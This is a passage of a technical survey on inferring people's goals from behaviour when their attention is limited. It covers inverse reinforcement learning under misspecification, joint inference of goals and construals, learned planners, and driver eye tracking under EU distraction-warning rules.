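Banerjee and colleagues also compared the models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model makes the recorded behaviour more probable. According to a summary of the paper by the company OwnYourAI, attention-aware inverse planning scored 265 and standard inverse reinforcement learning scored 513. These secondhand figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers fitted three versions of the standard method and the summary doesn't specify which one scored 513. If the figures are totals for the 100 trips, the attention-aware model made an average trip about 12 times as probable as the standard model did.

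The attention-aware model was bound to do well because it had generated the trips. The researchers included it to show the best possible fit. They chose the scene to show that inverse reinforcement learning can fail, so the result doesn't indicate how often it would fail.

The choice of extra rewards matters too. Both rewards apply equally to the two patches between the cones, so the fitted model could not make the second patch more attractive without doing the same for the first. A model with more freedom could do better. In fact, if the reward may depend on every combination of state and action, some reward function reproduces any single policy $\pi$ that gives every action at least a small probability. To find it, set $Q(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)/\beta$ and work backwards:

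$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

A softmax driver with this reward behaves exactly as $\pi$ prescribes. But an observer who inferred this reward would conclude that the driver likes particular icy squares, and would predict badly once the ice was somewhere else. The inflexible model in the experiment at least fitted poorly, so the observer could tell that something was wrong, whereas a flexible model can fit perfectly and still be wrong about what the driver wants.

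### One driver with several policies

Even a completely flexible reward function yields only one policy, so it can't fully describe Banerjee and colleagues' driver, who forms a new construal for each trip and therefore switches between several policies.

Suppose a road has two ice patches, and the car returns to the same square between them. On half of the trips the driver has ice in mind and goes round both patches, and on the other half the driver crosses both. A single policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so its choice at the second patch can't depend on what happened at the first. The best it can do is cross each patch half the time, independently, so on half of all trips the simulated driver crosses one patch and avoids the other, which the real driver never does.

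The single policy gives each real trip a probability of one quarter, compared with one half under the correct model. Over 100 trips, that adds about 69 to the negative log-likelihood. An observer could fix this by letting the reward vary from trip to trip, but would then describe a driver who likes ice on some days and dislikes it on others.

This problem probably doesn't explain why the fitted driver in the experiment neglected the second patch. Every move in DrivingWorld takes the car up the road, so a single policy can match how often a driver visits each square by copying how often the driver takes each action there. It can't match which squares the driver visits on the same trip. The neglect therefore suggests that the small set of rewards is the cause, although Banerjee and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

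### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage. They compare two learners that watch the same person and then act in the real task themselves. One takes the person's construal into account, and the other assumes full awareness. The difference in how well they do is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \max_{s,a} \big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1$$

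Here $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty, $T$ is the real transition function, and $\tilde T$ is the one the person plans with. The last factor measures the mismatch between $T$ and $\tilde T$. For each state and action, it adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states, then takes the largest total. Someone who overlooks a 10% chance of a collision puts its probability 0.1 too low and the probability of staying safe 0.1 too high, so the mismatch is 0.2.

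With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 0.9/0.01 × 0.2 = 18. But with these settings every policy is worth between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20, and the limit excludes very little. For an overlooked ice patch in DrivingWorld, with its 0.4 chance of a slip, the mismatch is 0.8 and the formula gives 72, which excludes nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit excludes nothing for any mismatch above about 0.02. So the formula allows for large errors but doesn't predict that they will occur.

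The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which addresses a slightly different problem. Its example is a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations given in a car with different technical characteristics. That demonstrator plans and acts in the same world, whereas an inattentive person plans in a simplified world and acts in the real one. Adapting the usual argument to the inattentive person doubles the limit, from 18 to 36.

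Viano and colleagues show that the limit is tight for their problem, meaning that some cases reach it, though those cases may be unusual. The formula uses the worst mismatch anywhere in the task, so a hazard on a street nobody takes counts as much as one on the person's route. It also concerns the learner's performance rather than the accuracy of its reward function, so an observer could badly misjudge how much someone minds bicycles and still walk to the shops without incident.

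Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require a theory of attention. Their learner is trained to handle the most damaging transition function within a chosen distance of its own. In their experiments, it performed more reliably under a mismatch than the standard method. This protects the learner's performance, but it can't be used to detect that the person in the bike lane needs a warning.

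### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct answer?

No model of attention will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the estimate of what a person wants. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) find that a small error in a model of human behavior can cause a large error in the estimate in the worst case, but tends to cause only a small one in more typical cases.

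They measure the error in the model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two agree and grows as their probabilities for actions differ more. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, they prove that in the worst case the estimated reward can be very far from the person's real reward, however small the model's error is.

The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves as the model expects, except that for certain rewards they are enormously more likely to choose the exact actions in the recording. This increase applies only within a very narrow window around each recorded action, so the overall probabilities hardly change, but the recording becomes strong evidence for those rewards. Real people have no reason to favour the precise steering angles that somebody recorded, and Hong and colleagues accept that the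 construction is unlikely in practice.

Their positive result requires both the person and the model to respond smoothly to changes in the reward. As a reward grows, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. If this holds with strength $c$, the expected squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the KL divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. They also bound the divergence for people with false beliefs about what happens next, which is how a construal works:

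$$\text{average divergence} \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\Delta_P$ is the mismatch in transition functions, calculated as before. With four actions and the settings above, the bound is 160, while guessing among four actions at random never gives a divergence above 1.4. So the number is of little use, but the formula shows that the error goes to zero as the mismatch does.

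However, value-guided construal could break the smoothness condition. Suppose the prize for reaching a destination grows. At first, a driver who hasn't noticed an ice patch hurries straight across it more often and takes fewer detours. Once the prize is large enough, losing it in a crash outweighs the one-point penalty for keeping the ice in mind, so the driver notices the ice and detours become common again.

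Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then estimated where the players wanted to land, using models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation. The estimates became more accurate as the models got closer to the imitation, with no sudden failures. But the intermediate models mixed near-optimal play with the imitation in every state, so the test doesn't cover a model that is right almost everywhere and badly wrong around one kind of object.

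Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask what an observer with unlimited data would conclude. In their framework, a model is robust to a mistake if the estimated reward is always equivalent to the true one. One test of equivalence is whether both rewards make the same policies optimal. They find that the softmax model is robust to many mistakes, while a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is robust to none. But no standard model is robust to a wrong transition function or discount rate, and inattention amounts to planning with a wrong transition function.

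A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a very wide range of models, even arbitrarily small errors of these kinds can make the estimate far off. For example, a driver who gains 600 points whenever the car slips on ice and loses 400 whenever it doesn't is indifferent to ice if the chance of a slip is 0.4, because the gains and losses cancel on average. If an observer puts the chance at 0.41, the same rewards would make ice worth 10 points, so the observer rejects them and looks for others. If the gains and losses were a hundred times larger, the discrepancy would be 1,000 points.

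Hong and colleagues' positive result is compatible with this because the two start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that the data determine a single answer. The theory of misspecification allows any reward function, including bizarre ones like the driver's above. An observer who estimates a few sensible quantities, such as how much a driver minds delays and collisions, is therefore safer than one who gives every square of the road its own reward. However, the safer approach gets a poorer fit, as in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment.

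### Mistakes that reveal more than good decisions

This section has so far treated inattention only as a source of error. But Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants than rational behaviour does, if the observer models it correctly.

They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random tasks with 64 possible reward functions each. With enough data, all but one of the types had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. Many other settings made it harder, so the result shows that irrationality can help inference, but not that it does for the average person.

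"Attention-Aware Inverse Planning" shows why with a simulated driver who has one of four possible sets of preferences and is approaching two other cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars whatever their preferences, so an observer learns almost nothing about what they want. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges in most cases, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. Watching this driver tells the observer about as much as the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

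Limited attention could help in the same way, although Chan and colleagues did not test it. Suppose going round an ice patch takes no extra time. A fully attentive and perfectly rational driver goes round it whether a skid would lose them 1 point or 10, so an observer can't tell from the detour how much they mind skidding. Under value-guided construal, with a 0.4 chance of a skid and a one-point penalty for keeping the ice in mind, a driver notices the ice about 35% of the time if a skid loses them 1 point and 95% of the time if it loses them 10. The observer can then learn something about how much the driver minds skidding from how often they make the detour.

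To use this information, the observer has to know how the driver's attention works. When Chan and colleagues treated irrational people as merely noisy, the observer's estimates were sometimes worse than the initial guess. In one case, which resembles an oversight, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the observer concludes that they hardly care about the larger one.

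The model of the irrationality didn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still gave much better estimates than treating it as noise. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another gave better estimates than ignoring short-sightedness. If this carries over to attention, a rough estimate of someone's tendency to overlook ice would be better than none.

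Letting a program learn how people plan, without specifying their biases, is harder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that behaviour alone can't separate a person's planning method from their reward, and that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve this in general. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tested a learned planner in practice and found that it could give better estimates than a wrong assumption about how people plan. But replacing exact planning with a learnable approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the planner gained.

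### When simple noise is good enough

These results suggest that an observer can safely treat oversights as noise in some situations, the easiest being imitation. As Skalse and Abate point out, someone who wants a program to copy a demonstrator only needs a reward that leads to useful behaviour, even if it isn't the true one. An observer who wrongly explains a taxi driver's habits can still predict the next trip on the same streets. The error becomes a problem when the observer uses the estimated reward somewhere new, or uses it to decide what would be good for the driver.

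Treating mistakes as noise also works reasonably well when people usually notice what matters. Under the softmax rule, the most probable action is always the best one. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the observer will infer that the person's most frequent action in each state is the one they want. This inference is correct as long as that action is their best one.

The driver in the worked example of the bias calculation detours 95% of the time with the ice in mind and 5% of the time otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, an observer who assumes the driver is fully aware would infer the following values.

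| How often the driver notices the ice | Detours | How much better the detour seems to the observer | How much better it is for a driver who has the ice in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 points | 2.94 points |
| 70% | 68% | 0.75 points | 2.94 points |
| 28% | 30% | −0.85 points | 2.94 points |

At 70%, the observer correctly infers that the driver prefers to avoid the ice, but estimates that preference at only a quarter of its true strength. A navigation system that relied on this estimate might send the driver over ice to save a minute. At 28%, the observer wrongly infers that the driver prefers the ice.

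An observer can check whether noise is the right explanation without a full model of attention. If it is, one value of $\beta$ should fit the driver about equally well near ice, cones and parked cars, once the model includes their different stakes. If that value fits badly only near ice, the driver probably has a specific problem with ice. The check doesn't reveal whether the driver overlooks ice or thinks it harmless, and a driver who overlooks everything equally often would pass. The observer also needs to know the stakes already, because if the reward for ice is unknown, adjusting it could make the model fit the driver's behavior there.

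## Can goals and attentional biases be inferred together?

Attention-aware inverse planning requires the observer to know what a driver wants, and inverse reinforcement learning requires knowing what the driver has taken into account. An observer of real people usually knows neither, so a method that estimated both from the same behaviour would be useful. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both, so any such method has to assume something about the errors people make.

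### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The observer knows the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out $p$ and $R$ from it.

Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The one-line proof is to let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

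So if a driver crosses ice and slows down for cones, one planner produces this behavior from the goal of arriving safely, and another produces it from the goal of crashing. Watching the driver for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy, including what the driver would do in situations that have never come up. The degeneracy that Ng and Russell found is milder, because an observer who knows that a person acts optimally can largely overcome it by watching them in enough different environments.

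The theorem also matters for machines designed to help people. For any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Without information about the person's planner, the machine can't rule out that reward function.

### Why simplicity does not help

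When there are too many explanations, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three explanations that are very simple but useless.

| Explanation | What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | Follows the same policy whatever the rewards are |
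| Greedy | Exactly the moves they make, worth 1 point each, with 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly the moves they make, worth −1 point each, with 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three reproduce the driver's behaviour perfectly, and each can be written as a program containing the policy and a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function must also produce the policy. The three useless explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

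Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A program that models a driver who wants to avoid crashes and is fairly good at it is about as simple as one that models a driver who wants to crash but acts against that goal, because the second program differs from the first only by two minus signs.

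A sensible explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to include information that the policy doesn't contain. For example, when an irrelevant number makes people offer more for wine or chocolate, a sensible explanation has to specify how much of the offer is bias and how much is taste. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but don't prove it. The other results hold for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write.

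### What the observer has to assume

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Their example is a poker player with a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two goals are opposites but lead to the same action. Seeing how she reached her decision could reveal her goal, but only if the observer could tell which parts of her reasoning referred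 to the cards and which to the opponent.

Value-guided construal is a strong assumption of this kind. It requires the driver to plan well for whatever they have in mind, which rules out a driver who wants to crash but consistently chooses actions that prevent it. But it still allows several ordinary explanations of the same behavior.

The driver in the earlier worked example avoids an ice patch on 30% of trips. They may notice the ice 28% of the time and then nearly always go round it, or they may always notice it but be in enough of a hurry to cross it 70% of the time. The detour rate is the same in both cases.

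A road with two similar patches of ice could help distinguish the inattentive driver from the hurried one. Suppose a driver has either both patches in mind for the whole trip or neither. The inattentive driver then avoids both on about 25% of trips, while the hurried driver, who chooses separately at each patch, avoids both on only 9%. But this test works only if attention varies between trips and goals do not. Somebody who notices all ice but is in a great hurry on 72% of days would avoid both patches as often as the inattentive driver.

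### Inferring a goal and a construal together

Rane and colleagues restrict the possible mistakes to a short list of construals. Their observer considers every combination of a reward function $R$ and a transition function $\tilde T$ that the person might be planning with. Given a recorded route $\zeta$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination:

$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R,\tilde T)\,\prod_t \pi_{(R,\tilde T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

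Here $\pi_{(R,\tilde T)}$ is the noisy policy of a person who has reward function $R$ and believes the world works as $\tilde T$ describes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which $\tilde T$ always equals the real transition function. To infer what the person wants, the observer adds up, for each reward function, the probabilities of all combinations that include it.

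Their example is a woman looking for coffee. She strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is open, she will go to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

They turned this into a set of mazes with notched blocks, like those used to study rigid construals. A pink goal stands for the bakery, a yellow goal for the restaurant, and the notches for unlocked buildings. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and knowledge of the notches, and sent each through three mazes. In the hard case, the walker prefers pink but doesn't know about the notches. This walker can reach the pink goal without a notch in the first maze, but settles for yellow in the other two.

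A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the two methods differ. Suppose that walkers choose their preferred goal nine times out of ten when they think they can reach both, and that the four explanations are equally likely at first. The observer sees one trip to pink and two to yellow.

| Preferred goal | Knows about the notches? | Probability of the three choices | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
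|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 82.6% |
| Pink | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.8% |
| Yellow | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9.2% |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7.4% |

The joint method gives a probability of about 83% that the walker prefers pink, while a method that considers only walkers who know about the notches gives 90% for yellow. Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. In the hard case, the reward-only method gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while the joint method was right. When the walker understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

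Joint inference needs at least one situation in which the suspected oversight makes no difference, and here the first maze provides it. Without that maze, the joint method would put the probability of a preference for pink at only 36%. This is still much better than the reward-only method's 1%, but too low for the observer to reach the right conclusion.

### A hundred human observers

Rane and colleagues also showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and preferred the pink goal. In the hard case, 70% judged the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three.

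These judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with the reward-only method. But each correlation is based on only four scenarios, and the difference comes mainly from the hard one. The 70% figure is better evidence, because observers who took the walker's choices at face value would mostly have answered yellow.

However, the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see, that some people ignore them, and that the pink goal may then seem out of reach. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once they are given it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The walkers were also simulated, so the results don't show that people or the joint method can work out what a real walker wants. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which feature people might overlook, and that a real street has countless other features.

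### Ignorance and temptation

Earlier work modeled preferences together with other kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considered people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It modeled temptation by dividing the value of a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

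In one of their examples, a person takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. They may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route that they know would tempt them, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The route is evidence that they like noodles only if they thought the noodle shop was open. Estimating beliefs and preferences jointly preserves this connection, which two separate estimates would lose.

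Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes in their own words, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three their model rated highest. In another experiment, someone went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants thought so too. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so participants could have been evenly split, but the result suggests that many people don't just assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

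### Learning someone's mistakes when the goal is known

Another solution is to split the problem in two. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) first uses people's behavior in tasks with known goals to estimate how they think the world works. It then keeps this estimate fixed and uses it to infer people's goals in new tasks.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case outside the laboratory. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game they are serving in. With this assumption and some restrictions on what the players might believe, economists can use the direction of their serves to estimate how the players think each serve affects their chances.

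The first step needs more than one training task. If a person always heads for the same target, a belief that every move leads straight there could explain their actions. That explanation fails when the person heads for several different targets, because the same move from the same place would have to lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues simulated people who had mixed up the controls in a seven-by-seven grid, and the estimates of those people's beliefs improved as the number of targets grew. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the simulated people's rewards, but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. A method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

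They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used, with nine possible landing sites. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, so they underestimated the forces on the spacecraft. The researchers built an assistant that inferred where a player expected the craft to go next and chose the action that would actually take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

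This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they were correct. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even if the estimates were wrong. The study also doesn't show that the method can tell players apart. The assistant for each new player used an estimate based on earlier players' data, and the new player's own data led to the same estimate.

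Attention-aware inverse planning could be the first step of a similar method. Researchers could estimate drivers' bias weights in a simulator where a points scheme fixes their goals, then use those weights to infer the drivers' goals on ordinary roads. But they couldn't reuse a driver's construal from the simulator, as Reddy and colleagues reused players' beliefs about the game, because a construal changes with the scene and the goal. They would have to assume that the bias weights stay the same, and weights estimated in a simulator might not apply on a familiar commute.

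### Learning how people plan

The methods so far all require researchers to decide in advance what kinds of mistake people make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner from data with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't reveal what the person wants, since someone who always does the opposite of what they want is also consistent. So they tried two further assumptions. One was that the rewards are known for some tasks, and the network learned from those tasks first. The other was that people plan near-optimally, so the network started out as a near-optimal planner and then adjusted to the data.

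They tested both on simulated people in small grids. The people were optimal, short-sighted, prone to temptation, or wrong about probabilities, and each type was simulated with and without random noise. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect using the estimated reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over six types of person without noise and six with it.

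| How the method models planning | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation, no learning | 96% | 48% |

The accuracy lost by using a network, which Shah and colleagues emphasise, outweighs the benefit of learning when people act without noise. When people are noisy, the learned planners did far better than the exact calculation, though it might match them if it allowed for the right amount of noise. Real people are noisy, so the second column is more relevant.

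When the second version did not start from a near-optimal planner, its average score was below 3%, as expected from the theorem. None of the simulated people overlooked objects. The closest to this was the overconfident person, who underestimates the chance of an unlikely outcome such as a slip. For the noisy version of this person, the network that learned from known rewards scored 79%, while the network that assumed noise scored 84%. So even in a simple grid, learning the planner didn't reliably handle the error most like inattention.

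The networks in this study are now old, and better ones could reduce the loss of accuracy, but they wouldn't remove the need for a starting assumption. More recent work still builds one in. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which aims to let robots learn from a few demonstrations, represents a person's intention as a short computer program. It finds the program by inverting a planner with limits on both its choice of steps and its movements.

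### What each method takes as known

Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy consists of 30 independent numbers. By their count, it takes 431 numbers to describe the person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate. Data can determine the policy's 30 numbers precisely, but the remaining 401 unknowns have to come from assumptions.

| Method | What it takes as known | What it estimates |
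|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | The person sees the task as it is and plans nearly optimally | Goals |
| Attention-aware inverse planning | Goals, and how people form construals | Bias weights |
| Rane and colleagues | A short list of possible construals | Goals and the current construal |
| Evans and colleagues | The possible kinds of false belief and impatience | Preferences, beliefs and impatience |
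| Reddy and colleagues | Goals in the training tasks, and that beliefs stay the same | Beliefs, then goals in new tasks |
| Shah and colleagues | That planning stays the same, and either some goals or near-optimal planning | The planner and the remaining goals |

*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) describes other recent methods that also relax one assumption at a time. One learns the constraints on a task but keeps its basic reward fixed, and another lets rewards change over time. *General agents contain world models* (2025) works in the opposite direction from inverse reinforcement learning, inferring an agent's model of the world from its goals and policy. The result applies to agents that are good at achieving many goals, so it helps little when an oversight makes a person fail. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and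 Stochasticity* (2026), gives a case where the method can't work. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on how the world works, so nothing about the world can be inferred from it.

Even a correct assumption about beliefs doesn't determine the goals completely. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who knows the transition function and discount rate, and has unlimited data, can't distinguish a reward function $r$ from

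$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

for any function $h$. In effect, the person receives a bonus on entering each state and pays it back on leaving, so the best plan stays the same. Rawat and Rust point out that such reward functions can predict different behaviour once the transition function changes. For an inattentive driver, that could happen as soon as they notice the ice and start planning with it in mind. They add that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition functions can determine the rewards up to a constant.

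An observer may be able to predict behaviour without settling on one explanation for it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible given what the observer doesn't know about an agent's model of the world. If every plausible explanation of a driver's behaviour implies that they will cross the next ice patch, the observer can expect them to cross it without knowing which explanation is correct.

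*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) found a more favourable case in simple yes-or-no decisions. Under certain conditions, an observer can identify exactly how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This is easier when the right decision is less certain. A driver who isn't sure whether the road is icy has to weigh a needless detour against a possible skid, so their choice depends on how much they mind each. If they could see whether there was ice, they would do much the same thing however much they minded skidding.

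### Goals and bias weights in one calculation

Rane and colleagues estimate what somebody has in mind on a particular set of routes, but not a lasting bias. Banerjee and colleagues estimate a lasting bias, but only when the goals are known. The two methods could be combined:

$$P(R,\lambda \mid \zeta) \propto P(R,\lambda) \sum_C \Big[\prod_t \pi_{C,R}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\,\pi_{\lambda,R}(C \mid s_1)$$

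The reward function $R$ appears in both factors after the sum because it affects both what the driver does with a construal and which construals are worth having. Neither paper carries out this calculation. It would be slow for the driving task because the network that Banerjee and colleagues used was trained on one particular set of rewards. Each candidate reward function would need a new network, unless a single network could take different rewards as an input.

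The observer would also need varied scenes, because a bias weight can affect attention in the same way as a change in goals. In DrivingWorld, a slip on ice between two cones has an expected loss of 4 points. If a driver minds every loss half as much as the observer assumed, noticing this ice is worth 2 points less to them. A bias weight of −2 would have the same effect on their attention. Between two parked cars, the expected loss is about 80 points, so the same difference in goals makes noticing the ice worth about 40 points less, while the bias weight is still −2. An observer who sees the driver in both places may be able to tell a weak aversion to crashing from a tendency to overlook ice.

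## Does eye tracking make the inference unnecessary?

A camera pointed at the driver's face can measure where their eyes point, but not whether they have noticed the ice. Drivers can miss things they look at and notice things they aren't looking at. Gaze is therefore one more piece of evidence about a driver's construal, and an observer still needs a model to interpret it.

### From a face to an object

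A gaze-estimation system may report a zone, such as the windscreen, or a more precise direction or point. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) instead describes a network that takes an image of the driver's face and a list of the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in view, and predicts which one the driver is looking at. Attention-aware inverse planning would need this kind of output, because a construal is a set of objects.

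It is hard to identify which object a driver is looking at because distant objects look small. A motorcycle 80 centimetres wide and 80 metres away covers about 0.6 degrees of the driver's view, so a one-degree error in the estimated gaze direction can place the gaze on the empty road beside it. According to *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026), researchers have still done little work on this problem, particularly with cheap two-camera systems.

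An image of the road can help a network estimate where a driver is looking. The network in *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) combines images of the driver's face, eyes and irises with an image of the traffic ahead, and its average error was 29.78% lower than that of earlier models. But using the traffic image could be a problem for research on attentional bias. If most drivers look at cyclists, a network trained on those drivers may estimate that a driver is looking at a cyclist when the gaze is unclear, and so hide the unusual driver who looks past cyclists.

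### What European cars have to detect

The European Union has required distraction-warning systems in new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) gives these dates, and the Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms that the second stage has taken effect for cars and vans.

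The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set the technical requirements for an area more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, which typically includes the lap and the gear lever. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who looks there for 3.5 seconds, during which the car travels at least 49 metres. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Difficult conditions can extend either limit by up to 1.5 seconds.

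A driver who stares through the windscreen and overlooks a cyclist will not trigger this warning, since the rules don't require the system to know what is on the road. The European Commission limited the rules to long periods of visual distraction because the technology was immature. It plans further requirements by July 2027, which may cover repeated short glances and cognitive distraction, where a driver's mind is elsewhere. Similar rules may spread beyond Europe. A United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the European one in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new type-approval regulation* (2026).

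The European rules also forbid the warning system from identifying the driver. This protects privacy, but it would make a driver's lasting bias harder to estimate in a shared car, because the system could not use the driver's face to link one trip to the next.

### Noticing without looking, and looking without noticing

People can take in a good deal through peripheral vision. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a review, cites a study in which drivers responded to a hazard before they looked directly at it. The review also warns against assuming that people are unaware of what they don't look at. For instance, distracted drivers look less at roadside billboards, perhaps because they recognise them as billboards and ignore them. In the maze experiment with eye tracking, participants also noticed some obstacles more than others while keeping their eyes on the centre.

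The opposite error may be more dangerous. After a crash, drivers often report that they looked but did not see the other vehicle. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, studied this in a simulator built around a real car. In the last of their three experiments, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and approached a crossroads with one vehicle coming from each side. The researchers set the vehicles at the distance at which they had estimated that each driver would pull out half the time. Four times, they stopped the simulator just as the driver began to pull out and asked which vehicles were approaching. Two of the four included a motorcycle.

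Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, and three failed to report a car. Of the 16 who failed to report a motorcycle, 11 had looked directly at it. The researchers compared each of these 11 cases with one in which the same driver did report a motorcycle.

| What the driver did | Motorcycle not reported | Motorcycle reported |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the motorcycle | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Head movements after the last look | 1.55 | 0.64 |
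| Time from the last look to pulling out | 2.2 seconds | 1.0 second |

The differences in the number and length of looks were not statistically significant, but the differences in head movements and time were. Robbins and colleagues therefore suspect that many drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it, as new views of the junction replaced it in memory.

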